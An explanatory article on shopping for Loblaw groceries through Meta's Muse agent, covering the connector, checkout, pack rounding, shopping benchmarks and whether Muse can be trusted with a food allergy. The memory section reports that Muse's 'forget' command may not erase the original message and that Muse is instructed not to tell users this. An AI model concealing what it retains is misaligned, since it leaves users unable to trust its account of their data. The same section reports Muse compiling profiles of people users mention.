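# Buying Loblaw groceries through Meta's Muse AI agent

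## What did Loblaw and Meta launch in November 2026?

On 18 November 2026, Loblaw Companies Limited, the Canadian supermarket and pharmacy company, opened its product catalogue to Muse, the personal AI agent from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The two companies say that people in Canada can ask Muse to plan their meals, fill a basket with Loblaw products and pay for it without leaving the agent. Loblaw describes this as agentic commerce, in which an AI agent finds the product, fills the basket or pays on the shopper's behalf. Muse had launched ten weeks earlier and had been available in Canada for two months.

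### AI agents and Muse

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out tasks for a person, such as filling a grocery basket, rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) explains that an ordinary computer program executes a job that a programmer has laid out. With a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, the program can look up what it needs and finish the job without step-by-step instructions. In the newspaper's example, a chatbot can help word a reply to an office email, while an agent could in theory read a colleague's message, work out how its owner would want to answer, and send the reply.

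Groceries work the same way. Someone who asks a chatbot for five dinners without nuts gets recipes and a list of ingredients, then has to find each item on a shop's website. An agent with access to the shop can find the items, choose brands and package sizes, and go on to the checkout. The agent takes over the tedious work, along with many small decisions. A wrong item on a chatbot's list does no harm until somebody buys it, but one in an agent's basket will be delivered unless the shopper spots it first, most likely when Muse asks for approval before a purchase.

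Muse looks like a text conversation to its users. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), they can give their agent a name and an avatar, and Meta meant it to be more proactive than a typical chatbot and to work for longer stretches. Each user's Muse has a separate computer in Meta's cloud, the Muse Secure VM, with a browser that the user can watch. The language model that runs the agent has a similar name, Muse Spark. According to Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse*, the agent can open a browser, fill out forms and keep working after the user has closed the app, and it comes back when something changes or when it needs permission.

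Meta promoted food-related uses from the start. Its examples in that post included turning an Instagram recipe video into a grocery list, suggesting a dinner party menu, and remembering friends' dietary restrictions before the invitations go out. Meta didn't name a grocer in the post, and the recipe example went no further than making the list.

Most people aged 18 or over can use Muse for free. Axios reported that the two paid plans cost $20 and $100 a month at the US launch, and that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expected "the vast majority of users" to manage on the free tier. Muse has no advertising. Wang also told Axios that Meta was exploring commerce as another source of revenue, which makes a large retailer a natural partner.

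Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, on iPhone, Android and the web. It launched Muse in Canada on 18 September, as Blake (2026) reported that day in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*. Meta told Canadians to download Muse from its website, and had also designed the agent to work through WhatsApp. Meta has also launched Muse in Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

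The Canadian service has lagged behind the American one in some respects. Blake (2026), in *Meta’s Muse Gets Real-Time Voice and Expressive Avatars, Not in Canada Yet*, reported that on 5 November Meta began rolling out Muse Voice, which lets users talk with the agent in real time, but only in the United States. Blake also reported that Apple's Canadian App Store still did not carry Muse. Muse Voice reached Canada on 18 November, the day of the Loblaw launch, on mobile devices, the web and Mac, according to To Do Canada's *Canadians Can Now Shop Loblaw Products Through Meta’s AI Agent Muse* (2026). To Do Canada did not mention the App Store, so some iPhone owners may still have to use the website or WhatsApp.

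Loblaw added a connector to Muse, a link that lets the agent read from and act in another company's service, in this case Loblaw's catalogue and checkout. Muse can also visit a shop's website in its browser, much as a person would, but a connector means the shop has agreed to the visit. In *Loblaw Is Now Letting AI Do Your Grocery Shopping*, written for the Ontario radio station Kool FM, Charlie (2026) noted that security concerns have led Amazon and some Canadian banks to restrict AI tools that act for customers.

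### Loblaw

Loblaw, based in Brampton, Ontario, describes itself as Canada's food and pharmacy leader and the nation's largest retailer (Retail IT Insights, 2026). It reported revenue of C$19.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025, which ended on 4 October (Loblaw, 2025). Retail Insider's *Loblaw reports revenue growth of 4.6% in Q3* (2025) lists C$13.6 billion from food retail and C$5.5 billion from the pharmacy chain Shoppers Drug Mart. Online sales rose 18 percent from the year before, about four times as fast as total revenue, so Loblaw already had a growing online business a year before the Muse launch.

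Loblaw runs many banners, or store brands, that differ by region and price, and few of its customers shop at a store named Loblaw. *Uber Eats and Loblaw Partner to Bring On-Demand Grocery Delivery* (2025), a release from Uber and Loblaw about an earlier delivery partnership, lists about a dozen banners, including Loblaws, Zehrs, Provigo, Maxi, No Frills, Real Canadian Superstore and the pharmacy chain Shoppers Drug Mart. No Frills is a discount chain, as is Maxi in Quebec.

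Loblaw's banners share an online grocery service, PC Express, and a loyalty programme, PC Optimum. PC stands for President's Choice, Loblaw's own product label. Customers use PC Express to order for pickup or delivery, according to Retail Insider's *Loblaw Expands AI Commerce With Google Gemini* (2026). Loblaw says PC Optimum customers earn and redeem more than $1 billion in points a year, and acknowledges that they may receive different offers depending on their preferences and activity.

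### What each company announced

The one concrete claim in Loblaw's release, published in French in Les News Eco's *Loblaw devient le premier détaillant canadien à proposer une expérience de magasinage* (2026), is that Canadians can use the Muse agent to shop at participating banners, from choosing a store to paying. Lauren Steinberg, Loblaw's chief digital officer, said that Canadians now discover products and decide what to buy in more places than before, and that "we want to make sure we're there for them". Steinberg presented the partnership as a way to offer choice, access to products and convenience. Loblaw added that it would keep testing new technologies. It gave no target for sales or users and offered shoppers no discount for ordering this way.

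To Do Canada reports Meta as saying that shoppers can do everything from meal planning to purchase inside the agent. The claim that has drawn the most attention is Meta's statement that Muse "can remember brand preferences and information like food allergies", which appears at the top of Global News' *Loblaw now allows users to buy groceries via Meta’s Muse AI*. Meta said this makes it easier to plan the following week because shoppers don't have to explain everything again.

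Only Meta made the claim about allergies. Loblaw, which supplies the catalogue, mentioned neither allergies nor remembering brands in its release. A parent in a hurry may also read too much into Meta's wording, which covers keeping a note that a child cannot eat peanuts but not checking every product in the basket against that note.

Loblaw called itself the first Canadian retailer to offer shopping of this kind. The title of MobileSyrup's *Loblaw is the first Canadian retailer to connect to Muse* (2026) is more exact, because it limits the "first" to Muse. Loblaw had been selling groceries through OpenAI's ChatGPT since Loblaw (2026) announced an app for it on 12 February, and Loblaw (2026) followed a week later with a Google deal for health, beauty and clothing products. The claim also covers only Canadian retailers, so foreign ones may have joined Muse earlier. Loblaw did not describe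 the arrangement as exclusive, so other Canadian grocers may be able to follow.

### What the companies left open

Loblaw did not name the participating banners. To Do Canada pointed this out that day, along with the lack of detail on checkout and delivery fees. The same basket can cost more at one banner than at another, and someone who lives near a No Frills will want to know whether Muse can order from it. Loblaw's Uber Eats deal was separate, so the banners available there don't show which ones Muse can use. A shopper can probably find out by trying, because the process Loblaw describes begins with choosing a store, so Muse has to offer some selection.

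Loblaw did not say in its release whether customers collect the order, have it delivered or can choose. MobileSyrup described the agent as helping with "grocery planning and food delivery", which suggests that delivery is possible. To compare Muse with PC Express, though, a shopper would also need to know the fee, the minimum order and the available time slots. Loblaw also did not promise the same prices on Muse as in its own app.

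In its release, Loblaw does not describe any steps between choosing a store and paying. It also does not mention PC Express or PC Optimum, although it said that orders go through PC Express when it opened its shop in ChatGPT. It is unclear from the announcement whether a Muse user needs a Loblaw account, whether the order earns loyalty points, and whom to contact about missing items. It is also unclear how users pay. Meta wrote in September that Muse can pay with Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, but Loblaw did not mention Link or any other wallet.

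Loblaw also did not disclose the terms of the deal, such as whether Meta earns a commission on each basket. Shoppers have some reason to care, because a commission could influence which brands the agent chooses. Wang's remark about commerce revenue shows that Meta was interested in earning money from sales before Loblaw joined, but not what the two companies agreed.

On 25 November, a week after the launch, a short item from Charlie, a local radio station, still referred to "participating Loblaw stores" without naming them or giving any fees. That is weak evidence that Loblaw had published nothing more by then, and the details may well be available inside Muse, where a shopper would look for them.

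## How does a request become a grocery order?

Muse plans the meal and fills the basket, the shopper approves the purchase, and Loblaw packs the order. Neither Meta nor Loblaw has published the full process. Two similar services suggest how the unpublished parts may work: Loblaw's earlier shop in ChatGPT, and the link between Muse and the British supermarket Sainsbury's, described in Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026).

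In the table, "documented" means Meta or Loblaw has described the step for Muse, and "inferred" means the step is based on how similar services work.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who does it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The shopper's message and anything Muse remembers | A task, such as dinner for six | Meta's Muse | Documented |
| Meal plan | The task | One or more dishes | Muse | Documented |
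| Ingredient list | The dishes and the number of people | Ingredients with quantities | Muse | List documented, quantities inferred |
| Choice of store | The shopper's location or preference | One Loblaw store | Shopper and Muse, with Loblaw's store data | Step documented, method inferred |
| Product matching | The ingredients and the store's catalogue | A product and a number of packs for each ingredient | Muse, with Loblaw's product data | Inferred |
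| Basket | The chosen products | A basket with a total | Muse fills it, Loblaw sets the prices | Filling documented, pricing inferred |
| Review | The basket | Approval or changes | Shopper | Approval documented |
| Payment | The approval and a payment method | A paid order | Muse and Loblaw's checkout | Payment inside Muse documented, division of work inferred |
| Picking and delivery | The paid order | Bags of groceries | Loblaw, perhaps with a delivery company | Inferred |

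### From the request to the basket

Suppose a shopper writes, "Dinner for six on Saturday, something with chicken and mushrooms." Muse also needs a rough budget and a list of what the guests won't eat. It can get these from the message, from saved information about the shopper, or by asking. It then suggests a dish and lists the ingredients. A language model can write a recipe without using Loblaw's catalogue, and checking the ingredients against the catalogue won't reveal a mistake in the recipe. If Muse lists too little pasta for six people, the order will still go through, and the shopper will be short of pasta on Saturday.

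Loblaw has not explained how Muse chooses a store. Loblaw's Lauren Steinberg told The Canadian Press (2026) that if shoppers share their postal code, the company's ChatGPT app can find nearby banners and then draws the ingredients from a store near them. According to Retail Insider's *Loblaw Launches Grocery Shopping in ChatGPT*, the app shows products that are in stock at that location. Loblaw had been running this system for nine months when it joined Muse, so it probably uses something similar there.

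Muse then has to match each ingredient to a product. A search for mushrooms might bring up white and brown ones, whole and sliced, in several pack sizes, along with tinned mushrooms and mushroom soup. Muse has to pick one and work out how many packs to buy. Neither Meta nor Loblaw has described how Muse makes this choice, which also affects which brands people buy.

The Sainsbury's link gives some idea of what Muse can take into account. Shoppers there can set a budget, dietary requirements or a meal plan. Business Quarter reports that Muse builds the basket from the supermarket's available products and promotions, including lower prices for Nectar loyalty members. Loblaw has not said whether Muse can use PC Optimum offers in the same way. Shoppers who rely on those offers may want to compare the basket with the PC Express app before paying.

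### Review, payment and delivery

Meta requires the shopper to approve each purchase separately, even if they have already connected the store and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* noted at the US launch that Muse can do "low-risk" tasks without asking. Adding mushrooms to a basket costs nothing, so Muse probably does it without asking. If so, the shopper may first see Muse's choices all together at the end, when only the purchase approval remains.

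People don't always read what they approve. In *Meta wants you to trust Muse*, Kantra (2026) cited figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of permission requests. Anthropic calls the resulting loss of attention "approval fatigue". The comparison with groceries is loose, because a programmer may see many requests in an afternoon, while a weekly shop needs only one purchase approval, which people may take more seriously. But that approval can cover forty products, and a wrong pack size is easy to miss in a long list.

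Payment is the clearest difference between Muse and Loblaw's earlier shop in ChatGPT. In ChatGPT, shoppers fill a basket in the chat, then move to PC Express to pay. With Muse, they can pay without leaving the agent, and Meta says Muse can use a one-time card number. Retail Insider argued in February that the hand-off to PC Express let Loblaw keep control of the transaction and the customer data. Loblaw may have kept much of that control with Muse too, if its own checkout still processes the order.

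When a shopper orders from Sainsbury's through Muse, the supermarket's own checkout processes the order, and Sainsbury's remains responsible for delivery, changes, cancellations and customer service. Loblaw hasn't confirmed that it has the same arrangement, but if it does, a shopper with a broken jar should contact Loblaw, not Meta.

Once the shopper has paid, the order probably joins the others from Loblaw's website and app. An employee collects the products from the shelves and packs them, so the ripeness of the avocados depends on that employee's choice, not on Muse. PC Express already handles pickup and delivery, and Loblaw has good reason to use the same staff and vans for orders from Muse.

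### How the connector works

Through the connector, Muse sends requests directly to Loblaw's computers and skips the pages that customers see. Meta built its first connectors with the companies concerned, according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026). Each connector includes the company's application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one program use another. It also includes skills, which are Meta's written instructions telling Muse how to use those commands well. Meta published this description two months before Loblaw joined, but the Loblaw connector probably has the same parts.

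Muse probably uses the commands that shops commonly offer to AI assistants. Magenable, an e-commerce consultancy, lists these: searching for products, fetching product details, changing the basket, checking stock, and applying vouchers or looking up delivery options. For the mushrooms, Muse might send the word "mushrooms" and a store number, and get back the name, pack size, price and stock level of each matching product. It would then send a second command to add two packs of one product to the basket.

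Many companies build such links with the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* explains that the shop or other service runs a "server" that provides its tools and data, and the AI agent uses them through a "client". Neither Meta nor Loblaw has said whether their connector uses this standard, but a shopper sees the same basket either way.

When Muse shops through its browser instead, it has to find the search box, type a word, read the results, press the right button and check that the product has reached the basket. Webdesigner Depot's *Meta Just Launched an AI That Uses Websites for You* explains that Muse's browser agent works from the page's accessibility tree, an outline of its text, buttons and form fields like the one that screen readers for blind people use. This is simpler than reading the page's code, but a pop-up, a badly labelled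 button or a new page design can still stop the agent.

A connector avoids most of these problems because the data arrive with labels. On a web page, "$5.00" may appear next to "$1.10 per 100 g" and a crossed-out "$6.00", and the agent has to work out which one the customer pays. Loblaw can also test the connector's commands and tell Meta before changing them.

In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) built four simulated online shops and compared how well AI agents did the same shopping tasks through different kinds of access. They used four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and scored the agents from 0 to 1 on whether they found all the right products and left out wrong ones. Agents that browsed the web pages averaged 0.67 and took almost five minutes per task. Agents with more direct access, including through the Model Context Protocol, averaged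 0.75 to 0.77 and took about one minute. The gain in accuracy was only moderate, probably because many mistakes come from choosing the wrong products rather than misreading a page.

Through the connector, Muse can only do what Loblaw's commands allow. For example, it can't send the person packing the order a note such as "green bananas, please" unless one of the commands covers such notes.

### Dinner for six, with prices

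If Muse suggests pasta with chicken, mushrooms and cream, the recipe gives exact amounts. Shops mostly sell fixed packs, so Muse has to convert those amounts into packs. The usual method is to divide the amount needed by the pack size and round up. For example, 500 g of mushrooms sold in 454 g packs would require two packs, because 500 ÷ 454 is about 1.1.

The prices and pack sizes in this table are made up. The "value used" column gives the cost of only the part of each pack that goes into the dinner.

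| Ingredient | Needed | Sold as | Bought | Cost | Value used | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 600 g | 500 g box, $2.50 | 2 | $5.00 | $3.00 | 400 g |
| Mushrooms | 500 g | 454 g pack, $5.00 | 2 | $10.00 | $5.51 | 408 g |
| Chicken thighs | 900 g | By weight, $14.00 per kg | 900 g | $12.60 | $12.60 | None |
| Cream | 400 ml | 473 ml carton, $4.00 | 1 | $4.00 | $3.38 | 73 ml |
| Parmesan | 120 g | 200 g piece, $8.00 | 1 | $8.00 | $4.80 | 80 g |
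| Onions | 300 g | 1 kg bag, $3.00 | 1 | $3.00 | $0.90 | 700 g |
| **Total** | | | | **$42.60** | **$30.19** | |

Rounding up adds $12.41 to the bill, or about 41 percent. Some of that isn't wasted, since the leftover onions and pasta will keep for another meal. The second pack of mushrooms is harder to justify because it costs $5.00 and covers a shortage of 46 g, which nobody would notice. An agent that follows the recipe exactly buys both packs, while a person in the shop would probably buy one.

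Muse may avoid this by asking whether 454 g is enough or looking for a smaller pack. If the store also had 227 g packs for $3.00, one of each size would cost $8.00 and save $2.00. Muse could also plan a second meal around the leftovers, which is one of the better reasons to let an agent plan a whole week. Neither company has said how Muse handles rounding. A shopper can add "round down where it doesn't matter" to the request and first check any product with a quantity of two or more.

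### What commonly goes wrong

Stock and prices differ between stores. The pasta dinner could cost less at No Frills than at Loblaws, and one of the two might have no fresh mushrooms that day. If the shopper changes the store after Muse has filled the basket, Muse should match every product again, because the packs and prices may be different. An order placed on Wednesday for Saturday is based on Wednesday's stock, so a product can also sell out before Saturday.

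Meat, cheese and loose vegetables are often sold by weight, so online grocers usually show an estimated price at checkout and charge for the actual weight after packing. In the example, the shopper orders 900 g of chicken for $12.60. If the tray closest to that weight is 980 g, it costs $13.72, and the total rises from $42.60 to $43.72. A shopper who approved an exact total may mistake this normal difference for an error. Loblaw hasn't explained how Muse presents estimated prices.

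Quantities can also be unclear when food is sold by weight. A "2" next to onions might mean two onions, two kilograms or two bags. A connector that labels units clearly reduces this risk, and the shopper can catch most of the remaining errors by checking the total, because two onions and two bags of onions differ in price by several dollars.

If a request is vague, Muse has to guess or ask what the shopper wants. "Some cheese" could mean a $4 block or a $15 wedge, and "the usual milk" only works if Muse has a record of which milk the shopper usually buys. If Muse asks about every product, the shopper won't save any time, so it helps to be exact about the things that matter and leave the rest open, as in "lactose-free cream, any brand of pasta, no more than $45 in total."

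Substitutions happen after the shopper has approved the basket. If a product is out of stock when staff pack the order, grocers usually either leave it out or send a similar one. Customers can often say beforehand whether they accept replacements. The shopper's approval in Muse covers the basket as it stood at checkout, so they may receive something that neither they nor Muse chose. For the pasta dinner, another brand of cream would be fine, but a tin of mushroom soup in place of mushrooms would spoil the dish. A replacement can be dangerous for someone with an allergy.

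Neither company has said whether Muse passes on substitution preferences or receives notice of replacements in time to ask the shopper. Until they do, it is safest to look for these settings in Loblaw's own app and to check the bags against the order when they arrive. Retail Insider reported that two-thirds of the 2,273 US online shoppers surveyed by the research firm Baymard wanted to deal with a person when an order goes wrong.

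### How often do agents get the shopping right?

Grocery shopping involves many simple tasks and many loosely worded ones. In tests from 2025, AI agents completed simple shopping tasks fairly often but struggled with loosely worded ones. Peeters, Steiner, Schwarz and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of browser agent, running on GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4, on 91 tasks in *WebMall*, a set of four simulated shops. The best agent completed 75 percent of the basic tasks, which included finding a specific product, comparing prices and checking out. On the advanced tasks, such as finding a suitable substitute or a product from a vague description, the best completion rate was 53 percent.

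*ShoppingBench*, by Wang, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), is harder. Its simulated shop holds more than 2.5 million real products, and its tasks include staying within a budget, using vouchers and finding one seller that has several products. GPT-4.1 completed fewer than half of them. A family might similarly ask Muse to keep to a budget, although a supermarket shopper doesn't have to search among different sellers.

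These scores probably understate what Muse can do. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones are much better at long, multi-step tasks. *WebMall* tested agents that had to use web pages, while Muse has a connector. On the other hand, the *WebMall* shops sold electronics, which have exact model numbers and don't vary in weight. Neither test required agents to plan a dinner for six or handle a substitution by a store employee, such as a different cream.

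Small error rates matter more on a long shopping list. If an agent picks the right product 95 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get a basket of 20 products entirely right only about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 99 percent accuracy, that figure rises to about 82 percent. Both accuracy rates are invented, but they show how an agent that is good at finding products can still get something wrong in many weekly shops. Most such mistakes would be minor, like sliced mushrooms in place of whole ones.

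Hands-on reviews of Muse are encouraging but limited. Bell (2026) tested it for a few days in September for *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* and found that it took very little learning. AInauten's *Meta’s Muse AI works and creeps me out* summarizes a test by The Verge in which shopping, email and trip planning mostly worked. That account is second-hand and gives no count of successes and failures. Both tests took place before Loblaw connected its catalogue, so they provide little evidence of whether Muse picks the right groceries there.

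"Muse can and will still make mistakes," Sheasha wrote on launch day, adding that Meta expected its safety systems to make them much less frequent and much less damaging. Webdesigner Depot mentions a Reuters report that Meta's internal testing had found reliability problems. A cautious shopper could start with a small pickup order of familiar products, since missing items are easy to replace while at the store.

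## Can Muse be relied on to remember a food allergy?

Muse can probably remember a food allergy a shopper has mentioned, but shoppers should not rely on it to keep the allergen out of their groceries. Meta has promised only that Muse will remember the allergy. To keep the allergen out, Muse would have to recall the allergy at the right moment, connect it with the right person and check the ingredients of every product. Loblaw would then have to deliver the products Muse had checked. Neither company has published a test of the whole process.

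### What Meta has promised

According to Global News, Meta says Muse "can remember brand preferences and information like food allergies". An agent has to treat the two very differently. A shopper will usually accept another brand of pasta if the store runs out of their favourite, but a shopper who is allergic to cashews can't accept a substitute that contains them.

Suppose a parent tells Muse that their son Leo is allergic to cashews. Two weeks later, the parent asks for a quick pasta dinner, and Muse adds a jar of pesto. Many jarred pestos contain cashews, which cost less than the traditional pine nuts. Muse's note about Leo's allergy helps only if Muse checks it while shopping and then checks the pesto's ingredients.

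### How an agent remembers

A language model works from the text it is given, and a new conversation normally starts without the text of the old one. Developers therefore give agents a memory outside the model. The agent saves facts in a file or database, then later searches them and gives the useful ones to the model with the new request. *Memory*, a help page from the software company Kindo, describes this process for Kindo's own assistant, which also saves or removes specific facts when the user asks.

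The search is the hard part. Many systems turn each note and each request into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects, and then pick the notes whose numbers are closest to the request's. The note "Leo is allergic to cashews" is close to "What can Leo eat?" but much further from "quick pasta dinner for Friday", which mentions neither Leo nor nuts. The search is therefore more likely to miss the note for the pasta request, even though that is the request that needs it.

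A developer can get around this by showing the model a short list of important facts, such as allergies, with every request. The list has to stay short because models overlook details more easily in a long text.

OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory does not retain every detail of every conversation, and that ChatGPT selects which information is relevant to a response. Muse is a different product and may do better, but it also has to store a food allergy and use it when it is relevant.

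### What is known about Muse's memory

Meta said at the US launch that Muse can act on details a person has mentioned only once. Most of what else is known comes from people who read the instructions Meta gives the agent. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reported that Muse writes pages about its user and the people mentioned in the user's chats and in any messages and emails it has read. Muse updates these pages every hour and analyses the day's conversations every night. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute the findings.

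Tech Times' *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), which relays a WIRED investigation, adds that each person gets a separate page with headings such as Facts, History and The relationship. Leo's allergy would fit under Facts, although Meta hasn't said where Muse puts such information. Muse also keeps a document called Memory for long-term preferences and commitments, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's Muse Is Better at Surveilling Than Helping Me* (2026), a summary of WIRED's review. Users can edit Memory but can't switch it off completely.

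TIME reported that users can read these notes in Muse's file browser or ask Muse to export a copy of its files. A parent can look up what Muse has written about Leo and correct it, which is more reliable than asking Muse whether it remembers. TIME doubted that most users know about the files.

Users can also tell Muse to "forget" specific things. TIME found that this does not necessarily erase the message in which the user first mentioned them, and that Muse has instructions not to point this out. Children can outgrow some allergies, so a parent may one day ask Muse to forget Leo's. Meta hasn't explained whether Muse could later find the old message and record the allergy again, in which case Leo might miss out on foods he could safely eat, such as pesto. It would be worse if a parent said "forget the nuts", meaning the topping on a cake, and Muse deleted the note about the allergy.

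### From the message to the right person

Muse first has to record the allergy correctly. It is unlikely to misinterpret "Leo is allergic to cashews", but it could record "nuts don't agree with Leo" as a dislike. An agent may also drop a detail each time it condenses its notes, so that a severe cashew allergy becomes "avoids nuts". Muse Voice, which is now available in Canada, could also mishear a spoken request.

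Muse can also record an allergy that nobody in the family has. If it reads an email from Leo's school about a classmate who is allergic to eggs, it might list an egg allergy on Leo's page. According to Tech Times, Muse's instructions are to rely only on the evidence it has and to treat an invented detail as worse than a blank. That should make such errors less common, but it may also lead Muse to leave out a real allergy that the parent has only hinted at.

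Muse must then recall the allergy in a later conversation. Besides the search problem, long tasks pose a risk. By the time Muse has planned five dinners and compared dozens of products, Leo's allergy may be thousands of words back, and the model may give it less weight. Sheasha wrote that Muse can also launch "swarms of subagents", helper agents that each take on part of a job. If Muse asks one to find a pesto, it has to pass on the allergy as well. Meta hasn't said whether Muse uses subagents for groceries.

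Muse then has to work out who will eat the food, such as whether the parent's order of dinner for six includes Leo. A cautious agent would leave cashews out of every order, which is simple and safe but annoying if Leo is away at camp for a month. A more flexible agent would have to know who is eating each time, and may guess wrong. It may also confuse two Leos in its notes, a son and a colleague.

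Meta says that one person's Muse does not share its data with other people's agents, a separation designed to protect privacy. If Leo's mother has told her Muse about his cashew allergy and his father orders the groceries through his own, the father's Muse may have no record of it. Each adult who orders food should therefore enter the allergy separately.

### Checking the ingredients

Once Muse has the right allergy and the right person, it needs complete information about the product. Canadian labels are a good source, within limits. Health Canada, the federal health department, keeps a list of priority allergens, the foods that cause most serious allergic reactions:

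- peanuts
- tree nuts, such as almonds, cashews and walnuts
- milk
- eggs
- fish
- crustaceans and molluscs
- soy
- wheat and triticale
- sesame
- mustard
- sulphites, which are preservatives and not true allergens but can cause similar reactions

When a packaged food with an ingredient list contains one of these, the manufacturer must name it in plain words, either in the list or in a "Contains" statement beside it. For example, the label must name milk even if the ingredient is whey or casein, and it must name cashews, not just tree nuts. This makes labels easier for an agent to check, because it can look for a small set of standard words.

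The rules help less with other allergies. Manufacturers may group some ingredients under a general name such as "spices", so a person allergic to coriander can't always find it on the label. Some foods that a shop packs from bulk on its own premises don't need an ingredient list.

"May contain" statements warn of a different risk, that an allergen may have got into the food by accident, for example because the factory makes two products on the same line. These statements are voluntary in Canada, so a jar of pesto without one may still come from a factory that handles cashews. An agent shouldn't treat a missing warning as proof that a food is safe. Muse also needs instructions on whether to exclude products that carry the warning, which Health Canada advises people with the allergy to avoid.

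Muse gets only the product data that Loblaw sends through the connector, and neither company has said whether that includes ingredients, "Contains" statements or "may contain" warnings. If the connector returns only a name, a price and a pack size for a jar of pesto, Muse has to rely on the model's general information about pesto. That may include the fact that pesto often contains nuts, but not the ingredients of that particular jar.

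The label on the delivered product is the ingredient list to trust, because even a full online list can be out of date. Manufacturers change their recipes, and a website may still show the old one. A shop may also have jars from before and after the change on the same shelf. Loblaw made no promise about the accuracy of its ingredient data when it announced the Muse partnership.

Sometimes the label is wrong too. Daily Hive's *Loblaw brand snacks recalled after reactions to undeclared ingredient* (2026) reported in August that the Canadian Food Inspection Agency had announced a nationwide recall of several snacks because they contained milk that the labels did not declare. They included President's Choice plant-based cheddar corn puffs and another brand's "vegan cheddar" puffs. A shopper with a milk allergy, or an agent filtering out milk, might well choose a vegan snack for safety, and could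 not have discovered the milk by reading the label.

An agent could help after such a recall by comparing the notice with the household's past orders and warning the family the same day. Neither Meta nor Loblaw has said that Muse does this.

Finally, a substitution can make the check useless, because the employee who packs the order won't know about Leo's allergy unless Loblaw passes it on. For products like pesto, where only some brands are safe, it is better to refuse substitutions.

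### How well do AI agents remember?

There is some evidence on agents' memory, but it offers little information about allergies. In October, Meta announced a more capable model, Muse Wonder. *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the model's "Active Memory" as carrying important context across conversations and retrieving the details that matter for the task at hand. Leo's parent needs an agent that can do this, because it must recognise that a cashew allergy is relevant to a pasta dinner.

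Meta tested Muse on its internal benchmark, MemoryBench. The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores as 85.6 for Muse Wonder, 81.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 81.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If these are percentages of correct answers, Muse Wonder got about one in seven wrong. The questions may be much harder than recalling a single allergy, so this error rate isn't a reliable estimate of how often Muse would forget one.

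The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, points out that Meta did not give the number of test items alongside the result. Luck alone could easily produce a four-point lead on a test with 100 questions, but would be unlikely to on a test with several thousand. The site could not get access to Muse Wonder, but it gave a 24-item recall test to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and two other models, and all four got every item right. Simple recall, at least in a short test, seems to be easy for current models.

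Many Muse users may not have the better model, Muse Wonder, yet. Meta said in October that it would come to Muse soon, starting with paying subscribers. Until then, Muse runs on Muse Spark, so the MemoryBench result for Muse Wonder doesn't apply.

Facts that change are harder to handle. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, describes a test of what happens when the facts in an agent's memory are no longer true. An agent with no memory scored 0.31. An agent that only added notes scored 0.21, as did one in which the newest note replaced the older one. The agents with memory probably did worse because they kept acting on old notes.

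Allergies change too. A doctor may find that Leo also reacts to pistachios, or that he can now eat baked egg but not scrambled egg. If Muse keeps the old note and misses the new one, it may filter out cashews but still order pistachio ice cream. Bronsdon also cites a survey of 435 papers which found that researchers had focused more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or discarding it.

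Neither these tests nor the shopping tests in the previous section put an allergy into Muse's memory and then checked a basket of groceries. A useful test would tell Muse about several families with different allergies, wait a few weeks, order many baskets without mentioning the allergies again, and count the unsafe products in them. It should also count the safe products that Muse wrongly left out, because an agent that refused to buy anything would get a perfect safety score.

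### What a small error rate adds up to

A household that places 50 orders a year with 40 items in each buys 2,000 items. Suppose Muse gets 1 item in 1,000 wrong, and each mistake is independent of the others. The household would then average two mistakes a year, and the chance of at least one in a given year would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent.

Most of these mistakes would have nothing to do with Leo's allergy. Muse might order the wrong size of yogurt, or salted butter instead of unsalted. To put Leo at risk, it would have to choose a product that contains cashews, and most groceries don't. The rates in the table are all invented, including the assumptions that 1 mistake in 20 brings in the allergen and that the family catches 9 out of 10 of those by reading labels.

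| Type of mistake | Rate per item | Expected per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong item | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 86% |
| Wrong item that contains the allergen | 1 in 20,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Wrong item that contains the allergen, and the family misses it | 1 in 200,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

The share of dangerous mistakes depends on the allergy. Milk and wheat are in far more products than cashews, so a family that avoids milk should expect a higher figure in the second row.

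Real mistakes also tend to come in groups. If Muse fails to recall the allergy, it checks none of the items in that basket. If it wrongly classifies a pesto as safe, it may order the same jar every month. At the same average error rate, grouped mistakes affect fewer families in any given year, but those families have several. A parent who finds one product with cashews in the bags should check the rest of the order, and then read Muse's note about Leo.

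### Is it still worth using?

People make mistakes with allergies too. A parent who has bought the same crackers for years may stop reading the label and miss a change in the recipe. A grandparent or babysitter may not know that pesto can contain cashews. If Loblaw supplies the ingredient lists, Muse can go through forty of them and check the familiar crackers as carefully as a new product. As a first filter, it could remove many unsuitable products before the shopper sees them.

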